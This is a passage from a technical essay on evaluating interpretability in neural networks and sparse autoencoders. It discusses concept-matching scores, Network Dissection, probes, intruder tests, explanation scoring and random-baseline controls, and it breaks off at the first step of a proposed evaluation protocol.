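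Even someone who understood every neuron in a language model could be unable to follow what it did with one word, because so many neurons are involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Listing which neurons to keep takes roughly 35,000 bits per token in the smallest model and 1 million in the largest, if each neuron is coded separately at the average rate.

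If Cammarata is right, predicting data well can produce units that people can name without further compression, at least in large modern networks. The reason to use an SAE would then be that it gives a shorter account of what a network does, and this benefit would have to outweigh the gaps from absorption and the dependence on the seed. For some purposes, SAEs may not give a shorter account. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviours and found that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from SAE latents.

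## Tests that start from a human concept

A neuron or latent that is easy to describe may not match anything people have a word for. To look for matches directly, researchers can choose a concept first, label the examples it applies to, and search for a neuron or latent that is active on the same examples. The result depends heavily on how they score the overlap and which examples they include.

### Scoring the overlap

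Let N be the set of inputs that activate a unit, and C the concept's extension. Precision is then the share of N that belongs to C, recall is the share of C that belongs to N, and the F1 formula used for word segmentation simplifies to

F1 = 2|N ∩ C| / (|N| + |C|),

where the bars mean the number of inputs in a set and N ∩ C contains the inputs in both sets. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap by the number of inputs in either set:

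IoU = |N ∩ C| / |N ∪ C|.

The unit for furry animals on grass, in the earlier example of 2,000 photographs, was active on 200 of them. It gets these scores for four categories:

| Category | Size | Overlap | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry animal | 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Grass | 500 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Dog | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
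| Dog on grass | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

IoU always ranks matches in the same order as F1, because IoU = F1/(2 − F1). Neither score shows whether a unit is too narrow or too broad for a concept. The unit's F1 is 0.67 for both furry animals and dogs on grass, but it is too narrow for the first, because it covers only half of them, and too broad for the second, because they make up only half of its examples.

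Both scores ignore photographs outside both sets, because counting them as agreement could give a high score even to a unit that was never active. Such a unit would agree with the category "dog" on 1,800 of the 2,000 photographs, the same number as the unit in this example.

A quicker method compares a concept's name with the written explanations of latents, instead of comparing examples. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, retrieving latents whose explanations are close in meaning to the name. In Gemma-2-2B, their search for "fox" kept returning latents for Fox News. They acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the explanations.

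### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored the units of image networks against 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most labels applied to individual pixels, so the researchers could test both whether a unit was active and where in the image.

For each unit, they set a threshold that its activity exceeded at only 0.5% of all locations in the data. They enlarged the unit's activity map to the image's size and calculated the IoU between the pixels above the threshold and the pixels with each label. They called the unit a detector for the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU was above 0.04.

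An IoU of 0.04 is a low cut-off, equivalent to an F1 of about 0.08, partly because the threshold on activity is strict. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels and a unit is active on 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05 even if every active pixel is correct. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. A "lamp detector" by this test could miss most of the pixels that show lamps.

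They also asked people whether the labels described the image patches that activated each unit most strongly. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, people accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels and 82% of the human descriptions. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) note that a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from the label set, even if people find the unit easy to understand.

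Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network gives the same output for every image, so its accuracy doesn't change. But the number of different concepts that individual units detected fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the number less.

As with the ball pictures, performance gave no reason to prefer one set of units, but the trained units matched labels far more often than random directions did. Something other than accuracy must explain this difference, and it depends on the details of training. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its representation during training.

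Most of these networks had learned from labelled images. Networks trained without labels, for example by colouring grey photographs or solving jigsaw puzzles, had many detectors for textures but few for objects. In 2017, much of the match with object names therefore seemed to come from labels. More recent models trained without labels can do better. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv3 and looked for latents for the tench, a kind of fish. In one ReLU SAE, the best single latent had an F1 of 0.45, and the inputs that activated five latents at once matched the category with an F1 of 0.77.

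### What a successful probe shows

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations. It learns a weight for each number in the activation vector h, and predicts that the concept applies when

w · h + b > 0.

Researchers test a trained probe on activations that were not used to train it. In Gemma-2-2B, a set of probes identified the first letter of a token with 95.8% accuracy.

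A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can read information about the concept from the activations, though the probe's accuracy still needs comparing with a random baseline. It does not show that any single unit carries that information. If Q rotates every activation vector h, a probe with weights Qw makes the same predictions as the original probe with weights w, because (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h. Probe accuracy would therefore have stayed the same when rotation removed 80% of AlexNet's detectors.

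A sparse probe can use only a few units, so it tests whether the information is concentrated. The classifier that led to the sentiment neuron is an example, because it was nearly as accurate with one unit as with all 4,096. But even a probe with one unit may rely on something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the logo on the cat photographs.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, did this with a GPT-2 model they had trained on facts about 1,000 invented people. Their concepts were six kinds of question, such as questions about someone's birth date or university. They first trained an SAE in the usual way, then continued its training with labels, which tied each concept to one reserved latent.

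Adding the direction of the "university" latent during a question about a birth date could make GPT-2 name the person's university instead. At the best strength, such swaps worked 85% of the time. Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the training objective:

| Training objective | Right latent most active (new wording) | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91% | 85% |
| Without keeping reserved latents uncorrelated with the rest | 69% | 5% |
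| Without tying reserved latents to the answers | 17% (chance) | 72% |

People could often read the second version's latents but could hardly use them to control the model. The third version's latents were harder to read but better for control, although its swaps needed a much stronger intervention. Reading a concept from a unit and controlling the model through it are therefore separate abilities and need separate tests.

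A failed intervention also doesn't prove that the model ignores a concept. On two-step questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", a linear probe recognised the relation almost perfectly, but its directions changed the answer as intended less often than the reserved latents, which succeeded at most 7.9% of the time. Yang and colleagues think the success rates were low because the model draws on many positions in the text, while they changed only one.

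### One concept across many latents

*AlignSAE* also includes an estimate of how widely an ordinary SAE spreads a concept. If Bₖ is latent k's share of all the activity on questions about a concept, the effective number of latents is

exp(−Σₖ Bₖ ln Bₖ).

The effective number of latents is 4 for four equally active latents, but 1.4 for two latents with shares of 90% and 10%. In the ordinary SAE, the effective number per concept ranged from hundreds to thousands, depending on the layer. With labels, it fell to about 1 from the middle layers onward.

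The contrast is probably exaggerated. The formula counts every latent that is active on a question about birth dates, including any that respond to people's names or to questions in general. For the SAE trained with labels, the published definition covers only the six reserved latents, so the result cannot exceed 6. The finding is stronger evidence that no single latent dominates the activity than that a thousand latents each represent part of "birth date".

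Yang and colleagues also calculated the mutual information gap, the disentanglement score described earlier. Out of a maximum of 1, it was 0.000 for the ordinary SAE and 0.173 with labels. But a low gap is hard to interpret. If two identical latents were both active on exactly the questions about birth dates, each would match the concept perfectly, but the gap would be 0.

### Which concepts a latent can match

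For some concepts, no single latent could match perfectly, however well the SAE was trained. Zhang and colleagues work out when this happens. In their terms, a latent *detects* a concept if it is active on every example of it, even if other inputs also activate it. It *separates* the concept if it is also inactive on everything else in the data. *Approximation* extends this comparison to all possible activation vectors, including those that no input in the data produces, and allows a small error ε. A latent could separate cats from everything else in the dataset but be active on an animal that the dataset did not include.

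The same definitions apply to a group of latents, which counts as active only when all its members are. A group can separate some concepts that a single latent cannot, because a ReLU latent is active on only one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model records temperature as a single number, with "cold" at 0, "mild" at 1 and "hot" at 2. A latent that is active above 1.5 separates "hot", but no single latent can separate "mild", because any latent active at 1 must also be active at 0 or 2. Two latents together can separate it if one is active above 0.5 and the other below 1.5.

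The general condition uses convex hulls. The convex hull of a set, Conv(C), is the smallest region that contains the set and every straight line between its points. If D is all the data outside the concept C, one ReLU latent can separate C exactly when

Conv(C) ∩ closure(Conv(D)) = ∅,

where the closure adds the region's boundary. In other words, the two hulls must not meet. "Mild" fails because it lies in the hull of "cold" and "hot". A group of latents needs only the weaker condition that no other data lie inside the concept's own hull or come arbitrarily close to it. "Extreme temperature", meaning cold or hot, fails even this, because its hull contains "mild".

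These results establish whether suitable latents could exist, not whether training would find them. They also don't apply to TopK SAEs, where competition between latents can give each one a more complicated region. Zhang and colleagues used artificial data to test a concept surrounded by others. The best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.41, and seven together had 0.89. In Yelp reviews, sentences from one-star reviews were the easiest for a linear classifier to distinguish, and those from four-star reviews were the hardest. This fits the temperature example, since one star is at the end of the scale and four stars is between other ratings.

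The result of a test can also depend on whether it starts from a concept or from a latent. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 photographs of birds, including 100 roosters, and the SAE has a latent for birds but none for roosters. Someone looking for the latent that best matches "rooster" will find the bird latent, with a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.18. Someone looking for the concept that best matches that latent will find "bird", with an F1 of 1.

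Zhang and colleagues used 1,628 concepts, including letters, prefixes and lists of words such as the weekdays, to measure how often such mismatches occur in Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they found the most selective latent that covered at least 70% of it, and then the smallest concept that covered at least 70% of that latent. This was the original concept only 0.3% of the time.

### First letters in 36 SAEs

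The first-letter test mentioned earlier gives examples of these mismatches. Zhang and colleagues used 168,964 tokens made up of English letters, some with a leading space. They put two example lines, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", before each token. They tested ReLU and TopK SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, each at six levels of sparsity. The 36 SAEs and 26 letters gave 936 pairs. For each pair, they used 80% of the tokens to choose a latent and the rest to score it.

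The rough matches reported earlier, in which the latent's extension and the letter's each contained at least 70% of the other, made up 5% of the pairs. The share was 9% for TopK SAEs and 2% for ReLU SAEs. In another 55% of the pairs, the latent covered almost all of the letter's extension, with a median recall of 0.97, but its own extension was 2.7 times as large. A latent with exactly those values would have a precision of 0.36 and an F1 of 0.52. In most of the remaining pairs, the latent also covered another letter, or the SAE had no latent selective enough to count.

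Choosing the latent with the highest F1 gave the same latent in 63% of the pairs, and the share of rough matches was still 5%. No latent in any of the SAEs matched a letter exactly, although the probes predicted first letters accurately from the same activations.

As with the "b" latent, the extra tokens mostly had the letter near the start. Each letter's latent was active on 25–90% of the tokens with that letter in second place but not first, and on 3–27% of those with it in neither place. The tokens the latents missed were often foreign, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". Gemma seems to represent the first letters of these words only weakly. Absorption accounted for 19% of all the missed tokens.

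#### How the choice of examples hides the mismatch

A typical latent from the 55% is active on 97% of tokens with the right first letter, so someone who tested it only on those tokens could easily conclude that it represented the letter. Checking that it did not also cover another whole letter would not reveal the problem. The latent passed that check in 570 of the 936 pairs, but it had a precision of at least 0.7 in only 50 of those.

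Held-out examples can also be misleading if they include too few negatives. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 of the 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary, and a proposed description fits all 1,000 but also 5% of the others. On a sample of 100 active and 100 inactive tokens, the description makes five mistakes and has an F1 of 0.98. On the whole vocabulary, it wrongly includes 4,950 tokens and its F1 is 0.29.

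The letter latents gave a similar result. On samples with equal numbers of tokens from each group, the description "contains the letter" had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.56 for "starts with the letter". On the whole vocabulary, neither these descriptions nor rules written by a language model scored above 0.65. The whole vocabulary is not a neutral sample either, because it gives a rare token such as "listBox" as much weight as a common word.

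### Protein features and expert labels

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each of the six layers of the smallest version of ESM-2, a language model that learns from unlabeled protein sequences and treats each amino acid as a token. They compared the latents with 433 biological concepts that experts had labeled in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. The concepts include binding sites and domains (sections of a protein with a characteristic structure or function).

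Simon and Zou counted a latent as a match if its F1 for a concept exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 neurons per layer matched, covering 15 concepts. When they shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs, no latents matched Swiss-Prot concepts, though hundreds matched individual types of amino acid. The matches to more complex concepts therefore depended on what ESM-2 had learned.

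However, their F1 is unusual because it combines precision over amino acids with recall over domains. A domain counts as recalled if the latent is active on any part of it. One latent was active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was 1 and its recall over amino acids was 0.011, for an F1 of about 0.02. With recall counted by domain, its recall and F1 were both 1. The latent is an excellent sign that the domain is present, but its extension is only a tiny part of the domain.

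A latent can also have an F1 above 0.5 when it is too broad. Three latents matched the beta barrels (barrel-shaped structures) of one family of receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to that family; the other two were active on beta barrels more generally. A latent that fully covered two equally common, unrelated concepts would have an F1 of 0.67 for each and count as a match for both. Liu, Lei and colleagues argue in *ProtSAE* that latents in protein models often mix several concepts.

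Some apparent errors came from missing labels. One latent was active on a motif called the Nudix box, including in a protein for which Swiss-Prot did not list the motif but another database, InterPro, did. Scores against a curated database can therefore understate precision when its annotations are incomplete.

Larger models seem to match more of the experts' concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the same scoring method to two sizes of ESM-2. SAEs on the version with 8 million parameters matched 72 or 95 of 476 concepts, depending on the type of SAE, while both types matched 233 on the version with 3 billion. Most of the improvement came from the model, since the type of SAE made little difference by comparison.

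## Tests that start from a learned unit

Researchers can also start with a topic, neuron or latent and ask whether a judge can work out what its examples have in common. This test needs no list of concepts, so it can reveal interpretable units that no label set covers. But a unit for furry animals on grass would pass the test easily, even though it matches no ordinary category. SAEs trained on networks that have learned nothing can also get high scores, which makes those scores weaker evidence than they seem.

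### Finding the word that doesn't belong

A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of probabilities for words. Researchers used to judge topics by showing a few good examples or by measuring how well the model predicted the words in new documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) instead gave people a task called word intrusion.

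A person sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words in one topic. The sixth, the intruder, has a low probability in that topic but a high one in another, so it doesn't stand out just by being rare. Most people quickly find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the other five words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and one guess in six will be right. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder:

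MP = (1/S) Σₛ 1(iₛ = ω),

where S is the number of people, iₛ is the word that person s chose, ω is the intruder, and 1(…) equals 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise.

Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Two of the three were latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats the topics in a document as nearly independent, and the correlated topic model (CTM), which can learn that some topics tend to occur together. Eight paid online workers did each set of ten tasks. For one newspaper topic with the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven of the eight workers picked "taxis", although it was one of the topic's most probable words.

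CTM usually predicted new documents better than LDA, and so compressed them better, but people found its intruders less often. Across all the models, better prediction tended to go with less meaningful topics. Results were similar in a second task, where people saw the beginning of a document and four topics, and tried to pick the topic that the model gave little weight in that document. Their choices matched CTM less closely than the other models, and the CTM versions that predicted best matched people's choices least.

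The differences in compression were small, however. If the published figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the nine models of Wikipedia needed between 10.66 and 10.87 bits per word, a range of 2%. These figures also exclude the bits needed to describe the model itself. For the newspaper articles, 150 topics over a vocabulary of 8,269 words require 1.24 million numbers, more than the roughly one million words in the whole collection. CTM may also have had harder tests, because an intruder from a closely related topic can fit in quite well, as Chang and colleagues point out. Their experiment is good evidence that a slightly shorter code need not have more meaningful units, but it doesn't show what much stronger compression would do.

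### Intruders among a latent's examples

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the task to SAEs, which they trained on four layers of a language model with 135 million parameters. Each trial has five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent at about the same strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Highlighting marks the tokens that activate the latent and, in the intruder, a similar number of tokens chosen at random.

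Across 56 latents, people found the intruder in 65% of trials on average, compared with 20% expected from guessing. With passages that activated the latent most strongly, they were right 78% of the time. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. Ranking the latents by the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, gave much the same order as ranking them by people's accuracy (rank correlation 0.85). The model's scores were mostly a little lower than people's, which suggests that it wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

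The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves, and they usually saw only 10 to 20 trials per latent. With 15 trials, a latent that people can recognise 65% of the time typically scores about 12 percentage points too high or too low by chance. The average over 56 latents is more reliable than any single score, but it comes from small SAEs on one small model.

Paulo and Belrose also ran trials in which all five passages activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of a latent's activity and one from the weakest tenth, a language model found the odd one 51% of the time. Strong and weak examples should look alike if each latent records only whether one concept is present. Because the model could often tell them apart, a label based on the strongest examples may fit the weaker ones badly.

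Intruder trials can also contain accidental clues. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used intruder trials on a model that predicts protein structure. The judge was right in 48% of the trials where the number of marks alone set the intruder apart, and in 32% of the others. In 5.8% of trials, the supposed intruder contained something that activated the latent.

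Even a clean trial gives little evidence about the limits of what a unit covers. Given four pictures of tennis players without visible rackets and one picture of a kitchen, the judge would find the trial equally easy whether the latent covered all tennis, all sport, or only tennis without rackets. The trial therefore can't reveal feature absorption, a problem that *DECODE* (2026) raises for all tests that examine one latent at a time.

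### Scoring a written explanation

An SAE has too many latents for people to examine, so researchers usually rely on explanation scores like those described earlier for sparse language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues based each description on up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated the latent. The judge, a second language model, then used only the description to predict which of 100 other passages activated the latent. Fifty did, at various strengths, and the other 50 were random passages that did not. The score was again the share of correct answers.

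This version is called detection. In another version, fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In simulation, the judge estimates the latent's activity on every token, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the real values.

Half the passages in this detection test activate the latent, a far larger share than in ordinary text. As in the first-letter tests, a description can therefore score well even if it also fits many ordinary passages that don't activate the latent. Several latents can also share a description. If separate latents cover tennis on grass, on clay and indoors, the description "tennis" could score well for each. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) concludes that even an accurate description may not identify the latent it was written for.

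#### Clues in the test passages

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents and their explanations. For 500 random latents from a GPT-2 SAE, Chen tested a rule that accepted a passage whenever its middle token was marked, ignoring both the explanation and the text. The rule's accuracy, averaged over active and inactive passages, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the explanations.

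The rule worked because the website had cut each active passage so that the strongest token was usually in the middle, while the marks in inactive passages rarely fell there. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in inactive passages had fallen at random, the rule would still have scored 0.880.

The language models showed little sign of using this clue. In the few cases where the rule gave the wrong answer, they rarely made the same mistake. Chen also ran simulation tests on passages cut at random points. One judge's estimates correlated with the latents' real activity at 0.331 when it had the right explanations, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations among latents. The explanations therefore contain information, but a raw score doesn't show how much of the score comes from them. Chen recommends reporting the judge's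 score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in explanation scores to choices in the testing procedure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin ran a standard explanation test five times on one SAE. The scores averaged 0.839 and varied so little that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs would be meaningful. But when Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAE designs, the random seed and the stage of training affected the scores more than the design did.

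A latent that is easy to describe isn't necessarily useful for controlling a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared 90 SAEs. In about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the higher explanation score was also better for steering the model's output, compared with 50% expected by chance. The association disappeared when they selected the latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions.

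### The monosemanticity score

For images, it is possible to leave out both the judge and the description. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another. They use a separate vision model to turn each image into a vector, and take the cosine sₙₘ between the vectors for images n and m as their similarity. They rescale the unit's activity so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by the rescaled activities aₙ and aₘ:

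MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ.

(The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead. However, the text describes a weighted average, and some latents reach a score of 1.00, which would be practically impossible with the published formula.)

For example, suppose a latent is fully active on two pictures of koalas, whose similarity is 0.9, and on one picture of ice hockey, whose similarity to each koala picture is 0.1. The score is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 0.37. If the latent's activity on the hockey picture is only 0.2, the score rises to (0.9 + 0.02 + 0.02)/1.4, or 0.67.

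To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of 16 images, each containing the strongest examples for one unit. They asked which set looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. The study covered 1,000 pairs of units and 71 people, with three answers per pair decided by majority vote. People chose the unit with the higher score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, which is barely better than chance, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. (A table in the appendix gives 100% for the largest differences.)

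The score is therefore a reasonable measure of how alike a unit's strongest images look, but it favours narrow units. Photographs of furniture look less alike than close-ups of koalas, so a latent that matched "furniture" perfectly could score lower than one that matched only koala close-ups. In one comparison, SAEs with about one active latent per image had an average score of 0.37 but captured only 31% of the variance, while those with 50 active latents averaged 0.07 and captured 75%.

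Pach and colleagues also found that SAE latents scored far higher than the network's own neurons, but the comparison seems biased against neurons. The neurons averaged 0.0135 in each layer tested, with almost no variation. Most latents are 0 for most images, and those images don't count toward the score. A neuron usually has a positive or negative value for every image, and after rescaling, a typical image gets substantial weight. The neuron's score is therefore close to the average similarity between any two images in the collection, whatever its strongest examples look like.

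### SAEs on untrained networks

If explanation scores measure what a network has learned, they should fall when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before any training, and on trained models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. As another control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token.

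They scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in small models. Anthropic had found a clear difference between the two in its one-layer model in 2023.

Random networks may do so well because they still turn each token into a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can find latents for individual tokens. These latents are easy to describe because the text consists of words, but they follow spelling rather than meaning. In one untrained network, a latent was active at almost exactly the same strength on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, training equipment and Asics shoes. In a randomised network, a latent was equally active on "Christian" in "Christian leaders" and in the name of Hans Christian Andersen.

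Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones. They took each latent's strongest examples, calculated the share pₜ of its total activity that fell on each token t, and computed the entropy, −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ. The entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and high explanation scores. In random networks, entropy stayed low, and the latents that responded to many tokens were generally hard to explain.

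High average scores are therefore not evidence that a network learned those concepts. But the entropy results suggest that SAEs on trained networks find more than individual tokens, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Tests against a fixed list of concepts can also distinguish trained networks from randomized ones, as Simon and Zou found when they shuffled the weights of a protein model.

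### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues took the opposite approach, keeping the trained network and making part of the SAE random. They used three baselines:

- In a frozen decoder, every latent's direction stays at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when each latent should be active.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder again learns freely.
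- In a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to. Only its threshold and direction can change.

The explanation scores mentioned earlier were 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The other main results were 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The scores are close, but they don't all come from the same baseline. The table covers one type of SAE, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active latents per token.

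| SAE | Variance captured | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing result of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the editing result of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on both. Chance is 0.5 for probing, so the frozen decoder keeps most of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of latents, since a few of the 73,728 are likely to correlate with any given concept by luck. The gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE is somewhat wider when the probe can use five latents.

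The editing test replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still report that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others alone. An edit that did nothing would fail the first part and pass the second, for a score of about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, so it can hardly edit at all. Some of the trained SAEs could hardly edit either, scoring only 0.51 to 0.53 in a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, so a baseline could match them there with almost no ability to edit.

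Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

#### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results, but its directions are not fully random. Let s be a latent's random starting direction and t a target direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The latent could move to

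d = 0.8s + 0.6t.

This direction has a length of √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. Its cosine with s is 0.8, which the rule allows, and its cosine with t is 0.6. Random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the latent can move a long way towards the target. It can get slightly closer if it starts nearby. Among 73,728 random starting directions, the closest to a given target would usually have a cosine of about 0.09 with it, and moving that direction as far as the rule allows could raise the cosine to 0.67.

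Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting within the permitted distance of a particular target is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so no soft-frozen latent is likely to point exactly at the target. A latent can still be useful without doing so. The ordinary SAE that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina tested on known directions in a sparse language model reached an average cosine of only 0.465.

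Tighter limits show more clearly how much this freedom matters. The table uses the same type of SAE and the same layer as before, and the directions start evenly spread in every row. The second column gives the highest possible cosine with a target perpendicular to the starting direction.

| Minimum cosine with starting direction | Highest cosine with target | Variance captured | Probing, one latent | Editing |
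|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Probing scores hardly depend on how far the directions can move, so they are poor evidence that an SAE has learned the right ones. Editing, by contrast, barely works with fixed random directions, improves a great deal when they can move even slightly, and matches the trained SAE at a cosine of 0.8 with the starting directions. This soft-frozen result is better evidence that approximate directions are good enough for editing than that random ones are.

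Explanation scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder could still learn freely. A score of 0.87 therefore shows that latents can be easy to describe even if their directions are only roughly right, but it doesn't show that latents with random activity are easy to describe. The frozen encoder is the baseline for that question, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Explanation scores can thus show whether an SAE has learned when its latents should be active, but they are much less informative about whether it has found the directions that the network uses.

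### Recovering known directions

To measure recovery itself, Korznikov and colleagues used the artificial activations mentioned earlier, which had 100 dimensions and about 20 of the 3,200 known directions active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and level of sparsity. For each true direction fᵢ, they found the most similar latent direction dⱼ:

recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ),

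and they counted the direction as recovered if this exceeded 0.8.

| Type of SAE | Recovered, all directions equally common | Recovered, some far more common than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all 3,200 directions were equally common, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of them, although the three less successful types all captured about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs, while TopK limits the number for each input. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK does better because its stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

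On the uneven data, the SAEs recovered mostly common directions, which account for most of the activity. The most common directions were active on about 6% of inputs, and the rarest on about one in 300,000. The most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. TopK therefore probably found nearly everything that the data regularly contained. The missing directions would still matter to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

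Real features probably also depend on one another, unlike the directions in this test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore built a larger artificial data set from 16,384 known directions, with hierarchies and correlations among them. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four types of SAE on it, and TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true direction and the closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

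On real activations, versions of TopK with frozen parts did nearly as well as the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage comes from the artificial set-up. But their tests on real activations don't measure recovery, so TopK could still be better at recovery there. Artificial data can't show whether explanation scores track recovery, as Chanin notes, because the known directions don't correspond to anything in language that a judge could describe.

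### A minimum protocol

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and comparing them on every measure used to support it. Combined with the other controls, this suggests a minimum protocol for claiming that an SAE has found interpretable concepts the network learned. A claim that the latents match human categories would also need labels fixed beforehand.

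1. Choose latents at random, and test each one on weak as well as strong examples. Include inactive examples on closely related subjects, such as badminton for a tennis latent.
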